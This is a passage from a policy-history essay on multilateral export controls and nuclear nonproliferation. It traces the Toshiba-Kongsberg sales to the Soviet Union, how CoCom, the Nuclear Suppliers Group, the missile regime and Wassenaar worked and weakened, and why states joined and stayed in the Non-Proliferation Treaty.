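Around 1979, a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could shape large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation, agreed in 1981 to supply four for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply the computer controllers for about $2 million, according to the Norwegian study *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988). Each machine was two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once to cut complicated curves. CoCom's rules barred companies from selling the Soviet bloc controllers for more than two axes unless they had special permission.

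Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine applied to export a simpler two-axis model and said it was for a civilian electricity project. Kongsberg said its controllers were the two-axis version. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported in September 1987 that the lawyer who led a company inquiry had concluded that Toshiba Machine's most senior managers authorised the sales.

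Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. It reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The French government excused the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom "did not work very well".

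France had done something similar before. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington eventually supported the application because French firms already sold comparable presses, but France had never admitted those sales, so CoCom refused permission. Wrubel (1989) describes the case in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* and adds that until 1987 the United States overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom. Companies that obeyed the rules could therefore lose orders to competitors that evaded them.

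Kongsberg had been breaking the rules for much longer than Toshiba Machine. Norwegian police found that it had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most had only three axes. Wicken explains that Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and that many European engineers thought CoCom existed to protect American industry. Norway's government had accepted the rules, but nobody inspected Kongsberg's exports, so the government's acceptance had little effect on the company.

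### How Japan and Norway responded

In 1986 the United States twice presented Japan with evidence of the sales. Japan denied the allegations the first time and rejected them the second time based on information from Toshiba, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. In January 1987 Washington presented its evidence against both companies at a CoCom meeting. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks. Japan issued another denial and did not begin investigating until April, after the American press had reported the story and Congress had become interested.

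Both governments then acted quickly. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) lists most of the measures they took, and Wrubel gives the Japanese staffing plan.

| | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Action against the company | One-year ban on Toshiba Machine's trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries | Closure of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and an end to its trade with the Warsaw Pact |
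| Maximum prison sentence | Five years, up from three | Five years, under a new law |
| Time limit for prosecution | Five years | Ten years, up from two |
| Wider coverage | Services as well as goods | Services, technology and goods in transit |
| Staff | Plan for 80 export-control inspectors, up from 34 | Four more licensing officers and five to ten customs experts |

Norway's old two-year time limit had caused an immediate problem. The police finished investigating eight people on 3 June 1987, the day before the limit expired, and had charged only one of them.

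Congress wanted the United States to punish the companies as well. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their parent companies for two to five years. Estimates of Toshiba's annual sales in the United States ranged from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Even at the lower estimate, a two-year ban would have cost it $4.6 billion in sales, more than 160 times the price of the eight machines.

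The ban would have hurt American companies too. Apple relied on Toshiba for a printer, and several large American companies lobbied against the bill. The Reagan administration also opposed it, arguing that compulsory penalties would discourage Japan and Norway from cooperating just as they were improving their controls. It wanted to keep the threat of severe punishment but decide for itself when to carry it out.

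The law that Congress passed in August 1988 was milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years but only excluded Toshiba Corporation from US government contracts, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Japan had amended its export law almost a year earlier, so if American pressure led to this change, it must have been through the threat of penalties.

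The legal reforms lasted for decades. Norway's new law, passed in December 1987, and Japan's amended foreign exchange law remained the basis of each country's export controls. There is much less evidence about enforcement. In August 1987, American intelligence agencies found strong but inconclusive signs that Toshiba Corporation itself had been involved in sending chip technology to Eastern Europe since 1979. Japan promised a full investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing. The three-year American penalties ended as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is unclear from this case whether Japan and Norway would have kept enforcing the rules if the American threat had faded while the Soviet danger remained.

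### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American politicians were angry because they believed the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Some said the new propellers had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of what it had been. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear the submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy varied so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion, that nobody can have known the true figure.

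Wicken gives several reasons to doubt the largest claims. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers thought many small improvements had halved their noise every three years. At that pace, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years without imported machines. The shipyard had installed only two of the Toshiba machines by December 1983, after the Soviet navy had introduced several new classes of submarine. Experts also thought a nuclear submarine's machinery was usually easier to hear than its propeller. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on John Walker, an American naval officer whose spy ring had passed submarine secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years.

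The machines probably helped. Norwegian officials believed that Soviet workers could already make quiet propellers by hand, but only slowly, and that the machines let them equip a fleet of about 300 submarines much sooner. This account is more plausible than the claim that the machines alone transformed the fleet. Some officials also had a reason to exaggerate the machines' effect. *The Toshiba Case* reports that many in the US Defense Department used and leaked intelligence about the sales to argue for more spending on submarines.

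### Enforcing an agreed rule and imposing a new one

In 1987 Washington was asking Japan and Norway to enforce limits they had already accepted. The companies had deceived their own governments, which could punish them without giving up any authority. In 1982, by contrast, the European companies were doing what their governments wanted, and those governments could not have ordered them to stop without letting Washington overrule national trade policy.

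The European allies provide the best evidence that this difference mattered, because they faced both kinds of demand at about the same time. According to the National Academies panel, they resisted an American proposal to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list after the crackdown in Poland. Yet they agreed to add machine tools and the other goods in the 1982–85 review. Those rules were also new, but the allies had negotiated them and could see a military reason for them. The allies feared the Soviet Union and depended on the United States about as much in both cases, so neither fear nor dependence easily explains why they accepted one set of controls and rejected the other.

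Congress wrote a similar distinction into the 1988 law. A provision reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* required the president to penalise foreign companies that broke their own country's export rules. The penalties applied if the country had made those rules under the CoCom agreement and the breach had substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc in a critical technology. The provision would not have covered a European company that supplied the pipeline with its government's approval.

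Japan's behaviour fits this explanation less well. Japan had accepted the rule, but it denied the evidence for a year and acted only when Toshiba's American sales were at risk. Norway acted sooner, although Kongsberg sold almost nothing on the American market. Norway also had reasons to fear American displeasure, however, because Kongsberg had a contract to supply missiles to the US Navy and Norway relied on the United States for its defence.

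The allies also had less to lose by complying in 1987 than in 1982. The one-year trade ban cost Toshiba Machine an estimated $100 million or more, but the reforms required little more than new laws and a few dozen officials. If they had given up the pipeline, the Europeans would have lost jobs and a new source of energy. Japan and Norway also had their own reasons to worry about quieter submarines, since much of the Soviet fleet operated in the seas near them. A supporter of the interests view could explain both outcomes without mentioning CoCom's rules.

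An analysis in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, offers another explanation for the pipeline failure. Reagan had lifted the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union to keep a campaign promise, so American farmers could sell there while Washington told European manufacturers to stop. Martin's research on sanctions also suggests that allies are less likely to follow a leader that avoids heavy costs itself. This may help explain why the Europeans refused to join the pipeline embargo, though not why they held out after Washington began punishing their companies.

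An ally that depends heavily enough on the United States will sometimes accept a new rule, as West Germany did when it gave up its Soviet pipe contracts in 1962. In 1982, West Germany joined France, Britain and Italy in defying Washington, and the United States could not punish all four without damaging NATO.

A government may accept a rule and still not enforce it. France had accepted CoCom's limits on machine tools but excused its companies when they broke them, and Washington had usually overlooked such breaches. Toshiba Machine then decided that it could break the limits too.

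## Supplier groups that decide by consensus

CoCom's members could veto one another's most sensitive sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement let each government decide its own sales, and SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, describes their guidelines as politically rather than legally binding. These groups can change what their members sell only if the members value the restraint, or if someone pressures or rewards them outside the groups' meetings.

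### Nuclear suppliers after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began secret talks in London about what they should sell and on what terms. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, notes that the talks were difficult because some West European sellers wanted to export nuclear technology without burdensome rules. The United States wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. France and West Germany would not agree, so the group's 1978 guidelines required inspections only of what a buyer had imported. The guidelines called only for restraint in exporting plants that can produce bomb material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

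Meanwhile, the United States was trying to stop two sales. France had agreed to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, together with enrichment and plutonium plants. The United States pressed the buyers as well as the sellers. In August 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, offered Pakistan combat aircraft if it would give up the plant, and Congress passed laws under which countries that bought such technology could lose US aid. Pakistan refused. France pulled out in 1978, but West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.

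The size of the sales explains this difference better than American leverage does. West Germany depended on American protection much more than France did, but it stood to lose reactor orders worth billions of dollars, while France stood to lose the sale of a single plant. French officials had also come to suspect that Pakistan wanted a bomb, especially after it rejected a new design that would have made pure plutonium harder to obtain.

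Both sellers did promise not to export more plutonium plants, France in December 1976 and West Germany in June 1977. Making these promises was easier than breaking a signed contract, but it still closed off a possible market. The promises also help explain the fall in such sales that Gheorghe found after 1975. The effect on the two buyers was smaller. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Brazil finished only one of the eight German reactors, mainly because it ran short of money.

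### The 1992 rule and the exemption for India

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly with dual-use equipment from Western companies. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded with a list of dual-use goods. It also adopted a rule the United States had wanted in the 1970s, which required every buyer except the five recognised nuclear powers to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear facilities. Previously, India could accept inspections at an imported reactor and still make plutonium for weapons at another one nearby. Now it had to open both to inspectors if it wanted to buy from the group's members.

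West Germany had already adopted this policy for its own exports in 1990, and France had done so in 1991. The group's decision therefore came after the two governments that had resisted in London had changed their positions. It still mattered because it extended the policy to suppliers that had not yet adopted it.

India's power stations are the best evidence that the rule reduced supply. India refused to open its weapons facilities and had too little uranium of its own, so by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity. Within four years of regaining access to foreign uranium, they were running at close to 80 per cent, although new Indian mines also helped.

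But the group could not stop a member that wanted to sell anyway. In early 2001 Russia shipped fuel to an Indian power station, after 32 of 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. China joined the group in 2004 and then built several more reactors in Pakistan, which had not accepted full inspections either. China said that older agreements covered the sales. Other members disputed this but did not punish China.

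The United States, which had campaigned for the rule, then led the effort to exempt India from it. President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner and in 2005 promised it civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. The exemption needed the consent of all 45 members of the group, and in September 2008 Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out. American officials lobbied their governments intensively, India restated its promise on testing, and the holdouts gave way.

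The three governments presumably decided that a quarrel with Washington and Delhi would be worse than the exemption, whether or not anyone explicitly threatened them. India got most of what it wanted without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American companies gained little from the exemption. Fifteen years later, none had begun building a reactor in India, while Russia had expanded its project there.

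### Rocket engines and satellite launches

Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Under its strictest rule, members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the technology for making them. The rule also covers rockets that launch satellites, because they use much the same technology as long-range missiles.

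In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India engines that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to build more. India wanted the engines to launch satellites, and both governments argued that they were poorly suited to weapons because crews can't keep the fuel loaded for long. The United States said the sale broke the missile guidelines, although the Soviet Union had not joined the group. In May 1992 it banned American trade with Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency for two years, but Russia kept the contract, which it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

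In 1993 the Clinton administration warned that it might penalise more Russian companies. It also offered Russia a place in the space station programme, with $400 million for joint work, and permission to launch eight commercial satellites into high orbit by the end of 2000. In July Russia agreed to withhold the production technology and sell India only finished engines. It signed the agreements with Washington in September and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995.

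The original penalty had failed for 14 months, probably because Glavkosmos did little business with Americans. But the reward and the larger threat arrived together, so the timing can't show which one changed Russia's position. The reward also strengthened the threat, because exclusion from the American space business mattered much more once Russian companies had some of that business to lose.

The launch permits were a genuine reward by the test set out earlier. Most commercial satellites were American or contained American parts, and Russia needed US approval to launch them. That restriction predated the quarrel over the engines, so Washington was not just offering to lift a penalty it had recently invented. Another advantage of the permits was that Russia would use them over several years, and the United States could decide later whether to offer more.

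In 1998 Washington imposed sanctions on seven Russian organisations suspected of helping Iran's missile programme, and it used the prospect of additional launches to press Moscow for tighter controls. By then Russia had belonged to the missile group for three years. Its government had given up one well-known sale but could not or would not control what some of its institutes were doing. India received seven finished engines and spent the next two decades developing its own, which it first flew successfully in 2014.

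China's experience suggests that penalties alone did less to secure restraint. The United States imposed missile sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and lifted them the next year, after China promised to follow the group's guidelines. It reimposed sanctions in 1993 after concluding that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan. The United States offered China nothing comparable to Russia's place in the space station, although China also had closer military ties to Pakistan than Russia had to India.

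### The end of CoCom

CoCom had lost its purpose by the time Russia was negotiating over the engines. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many American allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Mastanduno wrote in 1992 that without a direct military threat there was "little to sustain Western Europe's interest" in the embargo. The members agreed in 1993 to dissolve CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

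The interests view predicts this when members stop fearing the target. It isn't a clean test, because Casey describes the United States as ambivalent too, so no determined leader was trying to hold the coalition together. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the members still agreed to keep their existing restrictions while they negotiated a replacement. They reached agreement on it in December 1995, so the controls had no organisation behind them for nearly two years. Habit and national law may have helped preserve the controls, though by then governments had far less reason to refuse sales to the former Soviet bloc.

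The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. It now has 42 members, while CoCom never had more than 17. The Americans gave up CoCom's veto over sales and its "no-undercut" rule, which had barred a member from approving a sale that another member had refused.

In place of these rules, Wassenaar's members notify each other of sales they have refused. Suppose Italy refuses to license a sensitive machine for a buyer outside the group and reports the refusal. The buyer then orders a nearly identical machine from a Swedish company. The Swedish government can approve the sale but must tell the other members. For goods on the sensitive list, the deadline is 60 days after the approval, so the machine may already have shipped when the other members are told.

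These notices make other members more likely to find out about a sale, but there is no agreed penalty for making one, so the notices deter only governments that already value the group. Competing suppliers also learn from a refusal notice that a customer is still looking for a seller. CoCom's no-undercut rule had stopped members from taking such orders.

In 2001 the US Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the supplier groups, partly because members could undercut each other. That year a senior Commerce Department official was already exploring agreements among a few important suppliers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington became more concerned with keeping weapons from terrorists. A broad group was better suited to that goal, and the criticism faded for more than a decade.

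### Russia's veto

Consensus became a much bigger problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since used its veto to block updates to Wassenaar's control list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The best-documented example is quantum computers, which many members wanted to control. The European Union later listed them among items that the supplier groups had failed to adopt. The United States has also introduced controls that Wassenaar had not adopted on metal 3D printers and several types of chipmaking equipment, but the American rule does not identify which member objected to each one.

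Russia did not block everything, and members agreed some changes at their December 2022 meeting, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) notes. The European Commission (2025) attributed the later difficulty in reaching decisions to Russia's behaviour. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Russia has continued to sell sensitive goods to unstable places and has used the group's information exchanges to gather intelligence. Russia can also learn what worries Western governments from notices meant to help members coordinate their refusals.

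The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any proposal would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. The others could leave and form a new group, but many governments base their own laws on Wassenaar's list, and European governments worry that China would see a new group as a coalition against it.

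### Matching controls

Instead, willing governments began writing similar controls into their national laws. The Netherlands and Japan did this for chipmaking tools in 2023. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia changed their control lists before the United States announced its own controls on 6 September. Britain said it wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system. Norway followed in October and stressed that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt them.

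The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), required a licence to export the new items to any country. It also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets companies send an item without an American licence to and among countries that have adopted equivalent controls on it.

By 2 December 2024, 14 partner countries qualified for at least some items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). They were Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia and Spain. Only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every entry in the bureau's table.

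| Item | Qualifying partners |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the newest chips | 13 |
| Very low-temperature cooling systems | 6 |
| Metal 3D printers | 5 |

Eight of the 14 qualified for something on the day the exception took effect, so the published reward can't have first prompted them to act. They may have expected it, because the rule followed what the bureau called "extensive discussions" with partners. The other six were added to the table over the next three months. Some of them were already preparing controls, and a new export law like Finland's takes more than a few days to write.

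The reward was also small. Close American allies that did not qualify still needed licences, but the bureau said it would normally grant them. Qualifying saved companies time and paperwork but gave them little they could not otherwise buy. The exception was also partly a threat, like the chip-tool exemption of December 2024, but the threat was too mild to explain why a government would accept a control it disliked.

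South Korea, for example, did not qualify for the exception in September 2024. The Asia Business Daily reported that the effect on Korean companies would probably be limited because the United States would normally grant their licences. In December the Korean government nevertheless announced plans to control 21 more items, including quantum computers and 3D printing. It adopted the controls on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The exception may have encouraged the change, but the government attributed it to discussions in the international supplier groups.

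In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased licensing for the United Arab Emirates, which is outside these groups. It did so partly in recognition of the country's commitment to effective export controls, and the decision also reflected Emirati military and commercial ties with the United States. The Emirati government and approved companies gained easier access to some highly sensitive goods, although advanced computing items still needed a licence. This was a bigger reward than close allies received under the 2024 exception.

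### One list for Europe

National controls left a gap inside the European Union. Goods move freely between its members, so a company could ship an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, then export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, warned about this loophole in 2024. EU law allowed governments to require licences for items on one another's national lists, but did not oblige them to.

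In May 2025 all 27 EU governments told the Commission that they had accepted additional commitments. The Commission then added the new items to the common EU list, which it published on 14 November 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes these as controls that EU governments supported but the multilateral groups could not agree on unanimously. The new items have their own "500 series" of codes. Quantum computers, for example, are item 4A506.

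With the EU update, at least 34 of Wassenaar's 42 members controlled exports of quantum computers. These were the 26 EU states in Wassenaar plus the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Russia's veto therefore slowed most of the group but did not stop them from adopting this control. More than 21 months passed between France's national control and the EU-wide one, during which exporters faced different rules in different countries. Europe as a whole still acted somewhat faster than Wassenaar, which can take three years, and the first governments acted much faster.

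The common list has not replaced national ones. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a new compilation of national controls in July 2026. A government can still impose controls before others do, but its neighbours may not adopt them.

### Which groups changed what suppliers sold

The nuclear group has the strongest record of changing what its members sell. Suppliers gave up a potentially valuable trade in enrichment and plutonium plants, and India ran short of nuclear fuel. The group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, yet its members mostly continued to refrain from selling complete plants, even though companies in West Germany and elsewhere sold sensitive parts to Pakistan and Iraq. Continued American pressure partly explains this restraint, but most suppliers also had their own reasons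 not to create another nuclear power, and relatively few customers wanted these plants.

The major exceptions came when a powerful supplier had a strategic reason to help a particular buyer. China wanted to support Pakistan, and the United States wanted closer relations with India. Smaller members could not stop China, and they eventually gave in to the United States. Voluntary restraint lasted longest where the great powers had no strategic reason to favour a buyer.

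The missile group changed the terms of Russia's engine sale, but only with help from American threats and rewards. Even the United States, its leading member, has been slow to apply the group's decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) did not add some changes the group had agreed as early as November 2018 to American regulations until December 2023. Members can also interpret their commitments strictly or loosely without asking the rest of the group. The United States has made it easier to export some drones on the missile control list to close partners, though not those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Mondaq's *BIS streamlines licensing requirements for certain civil UAV exports*.

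Wassenaar requires less of its members than either of the others, which may be one reason it has survived. Russia can remain a member without giving up sales, and Western governments don't have to trust Russia to keep using its control list. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar lists without being members. Wassenaar therefore has some influence over which goods need a licence in much of the world, but each government still decides whether to grant one.

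Matching controls have the same weakness. To qualify for the American exception, a government needs controls with equivalent technical limits. Unlike a CoCom member, it doesn't have to consult Washington about individual sales to China or respect American refusals.

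## Why states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed in it

Unlike the supplier groups, which limit what their members sell, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what its members build. It has worked better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but NTI counts only nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only state that has joined it, announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb.

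### The exchange in the treaty

The treaty opened for signature in 1968. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may develop civilian nuclear energy with help from members that already have the technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

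The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. (That includes North Korea, because the members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.)

Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, measure the material and install seals and cameras. The treaty doesn't ban members from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium for civilian use, so a member can legally come close to having a bomb. Inspectors therefore need to notice missing material early enough for other governments to respond.

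Inspections also make restraint less risky. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to neither it nor its neighbour having the bomb, 8 to having the only bomb, 4 to both having one, and 0 to only its neighbour having one. If p is the chance that the neighbour will refrain, refraining is worth 10p and building a bomb is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). The government will refrain only if p is above two-thirds, so it will build a bomb if it distrusts its neighbour enough, even though it would prefer that neither had one.

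An ally's protection can make up for some of this distrust. If protection raises the value of facing an armed neighbour from 0 to 3, the government will refrain as long as p is above one-third. The ally can also threaten to leave if the government builds a bomb. If losing the ally would lower the government's payoff by 2, it will refrain whatever it expects its neighbour to do.

The treaty contains no such protection. The United States provided it separately, through NATO and through defence treaties with countries such as Japan and South Korea.

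### West Germany and the threat of abandonment

West Germany faced Soviet forces across its eastern border and doubted that Washington would risk American cities to defend German ones. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but this did not rule out making them abroad or acquiring them from another country. Its defence minister secretly agreed in 1957 and 1958 to develop nuclear weapons with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power.

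Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examined West Germany's nuclear policy from 1954 to 1969. Many scholars have credited American protection with keeping West Germany from the bomb, and Gerzhoy argued that the United States also had to threaten to withdraw that protection if West Germany sought nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy thought such threats work when the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes that the protector will stay if it gives up the bomb. An ally that expects to be left on its own anyway has more reason to build one.

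West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, about a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. The previous government had been too divided to sign. American leverage was much the same under both governments, so it can't explain the timing. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which was eager for West Germany to sign. American pressure probably made an independent bomb too dangerous for West Germany to pursue, and Brandt's foreign policy led it to formally promise the restraint it had reluctantly accepted.

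Germany repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons when it reunified in 1990. American forces there then fell from more than 200,000 troops to about 35,000, and Germany made no move towards a bomb. But NATO still protected it and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so this is weak evidence that German restraint could survive without a security guarantee.

### Sanctions threats and the programmes that never began

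Few countries depended on American troops as much as West Germany did. Congress could threaten more countries with the laws it passed in 1976 and 1977, which cut off aid to those that bought enrichment or plutonium technology. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such threats worked mainly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes, much as Drezner argued about sanctions in general.

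His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), tests this statistically. If American sanctions caused the decline in new programmes, it should have been concentrated among countries that depended on the United States, whereas a cause that affected every country equally, such as better inspections, should have produced a decline everywhere. Miller found that dependent countries were less likely to seek the bomb after the late 1970s, and concluded that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explained the overall decline. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

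Miller found that the sanctions Washington imposed mostly failed, because governments with a lot to lose had usually given up beforehand. The one exception he allowed for is a dependent government that starts a programme because it underestimates the risk of sanctions. Washington can still stop such a government by making the threat credible.

Pakistan had good reason to doubt the threat. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. By the time Washington stopped the aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb.

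In ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald found his emphasis on sanctions convincing. But the statistics rest on a small number of programmes. Countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection too, and suppliers were tightening their rules during the same years. Those rules probably mattered most to countries that bought reactors from the West. Miller's comparison makes a purely global explanation less likely, but it can't fully separate the effect of sanctions from these other influences on America's partners.

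### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, fearing that the rest would follow, began a nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 while still trying to get the plant, so its membership is weak evidence of what it intended. Washington threatened to hold up a loan for a power reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French purchase in early 1976.

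Troop withdrawals therefore encouraged the programme, and a threat to end the alliance helped stop it. Gerzhoy's argument explains both effects. The 1971 withdrawal was going ahead whatever South Korea did about nuclear weapons, so it gave Park no reason to refrain. The later threat did give him a reason, because he could keep American protection by giving up the plant.

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued after ratifying the treaty in 1970. In 1976 it promised Washington that it would stop extracting plutonium, but in the 1980s it secretly resumed sensitive work. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

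Neither case shows that restraint outlasts the threat. Taiwan resumed its nuclear work when it thought it could avoid detection. South Korean scientists extracted a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, and the government disclosed both experiments only in 2004. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the danger from North Korea grew. That April, nearly fifty years after the French contract, the United States was still trying to reassure South Korea. It gave the country a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty.

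### How Washington won members

Most governments never needed this kind of pressure because they had no weapons programme to stop. But many were slow to join the treaty. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes their eventual membership mainly to American persuasion. She expects countries with close political and economic ties to the United States to join readily and others to require more effort.

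Gibbons studied Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, and found that American influence explained their decisions better than security worries, ideas of fairness or domestic economic interests did. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, Indonesia in 1979, Egypt in 1981 and Cuba in 2002, which is roughly the order of their closeness to Washington. Egypt also gained a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed a few months after it ratified.

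These cases are better at explaining why countries joined the treaty than why they have no nuclear weapons. A secret study for the Japanese government in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could build a bomb but would gain little security from one and would alarm other countries. American persuasion may have brought Japan into the treaty sooner without changing its decision about weapons.

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it. *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension* (Gibbons 2022) describes how hard American officials worked to win support for a permanent extension. More than 100 governments, a clear majority, sponsored the proposal. The United States still wanted every member to accept it, so the members also adopted promises on disarmament and a nuclear test ban, and a resolution calling for a Middle East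 free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and other Arab states had pressed for the resolution because Israel had nuclear weapons and was outside the treaty.

Several of those promises remain unfulfilled. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked an agreement because of a proposal for talks on the zone, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). No Arab state has left the treaty in response. The promises helped win acceptance of the permanent extension, but something else must be keeping the Arab states in, perhaps the fear that their neighbours would seek the bomb if they left.

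Washington had less success with inspections, where Gibbons calls its record mixed. Iraq's secret programme had shown that inspectors could not rely on governments to declare everything. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but others, including Egypt and Brazil, have not. Many countries without nuclear weapons saw no reason to accept new duties when the nuclear powers had done so little about disarmament.

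### North Korea takes the rewards and leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had offered to sell it power reactors if it did. The Soviet Union collapsed before building any. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. The next year North Korea announced it would leave, then suspended the decision.

In 1994 the United States sought UN sanctions on North Korea and considered bombing its nuclear complex, but also offered it a bargain. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year from a group of countries led by the United States. Because the United States combined threats with rewards, as it did in the dispute over Russian rocket engines, it is hard to say which mattered more.

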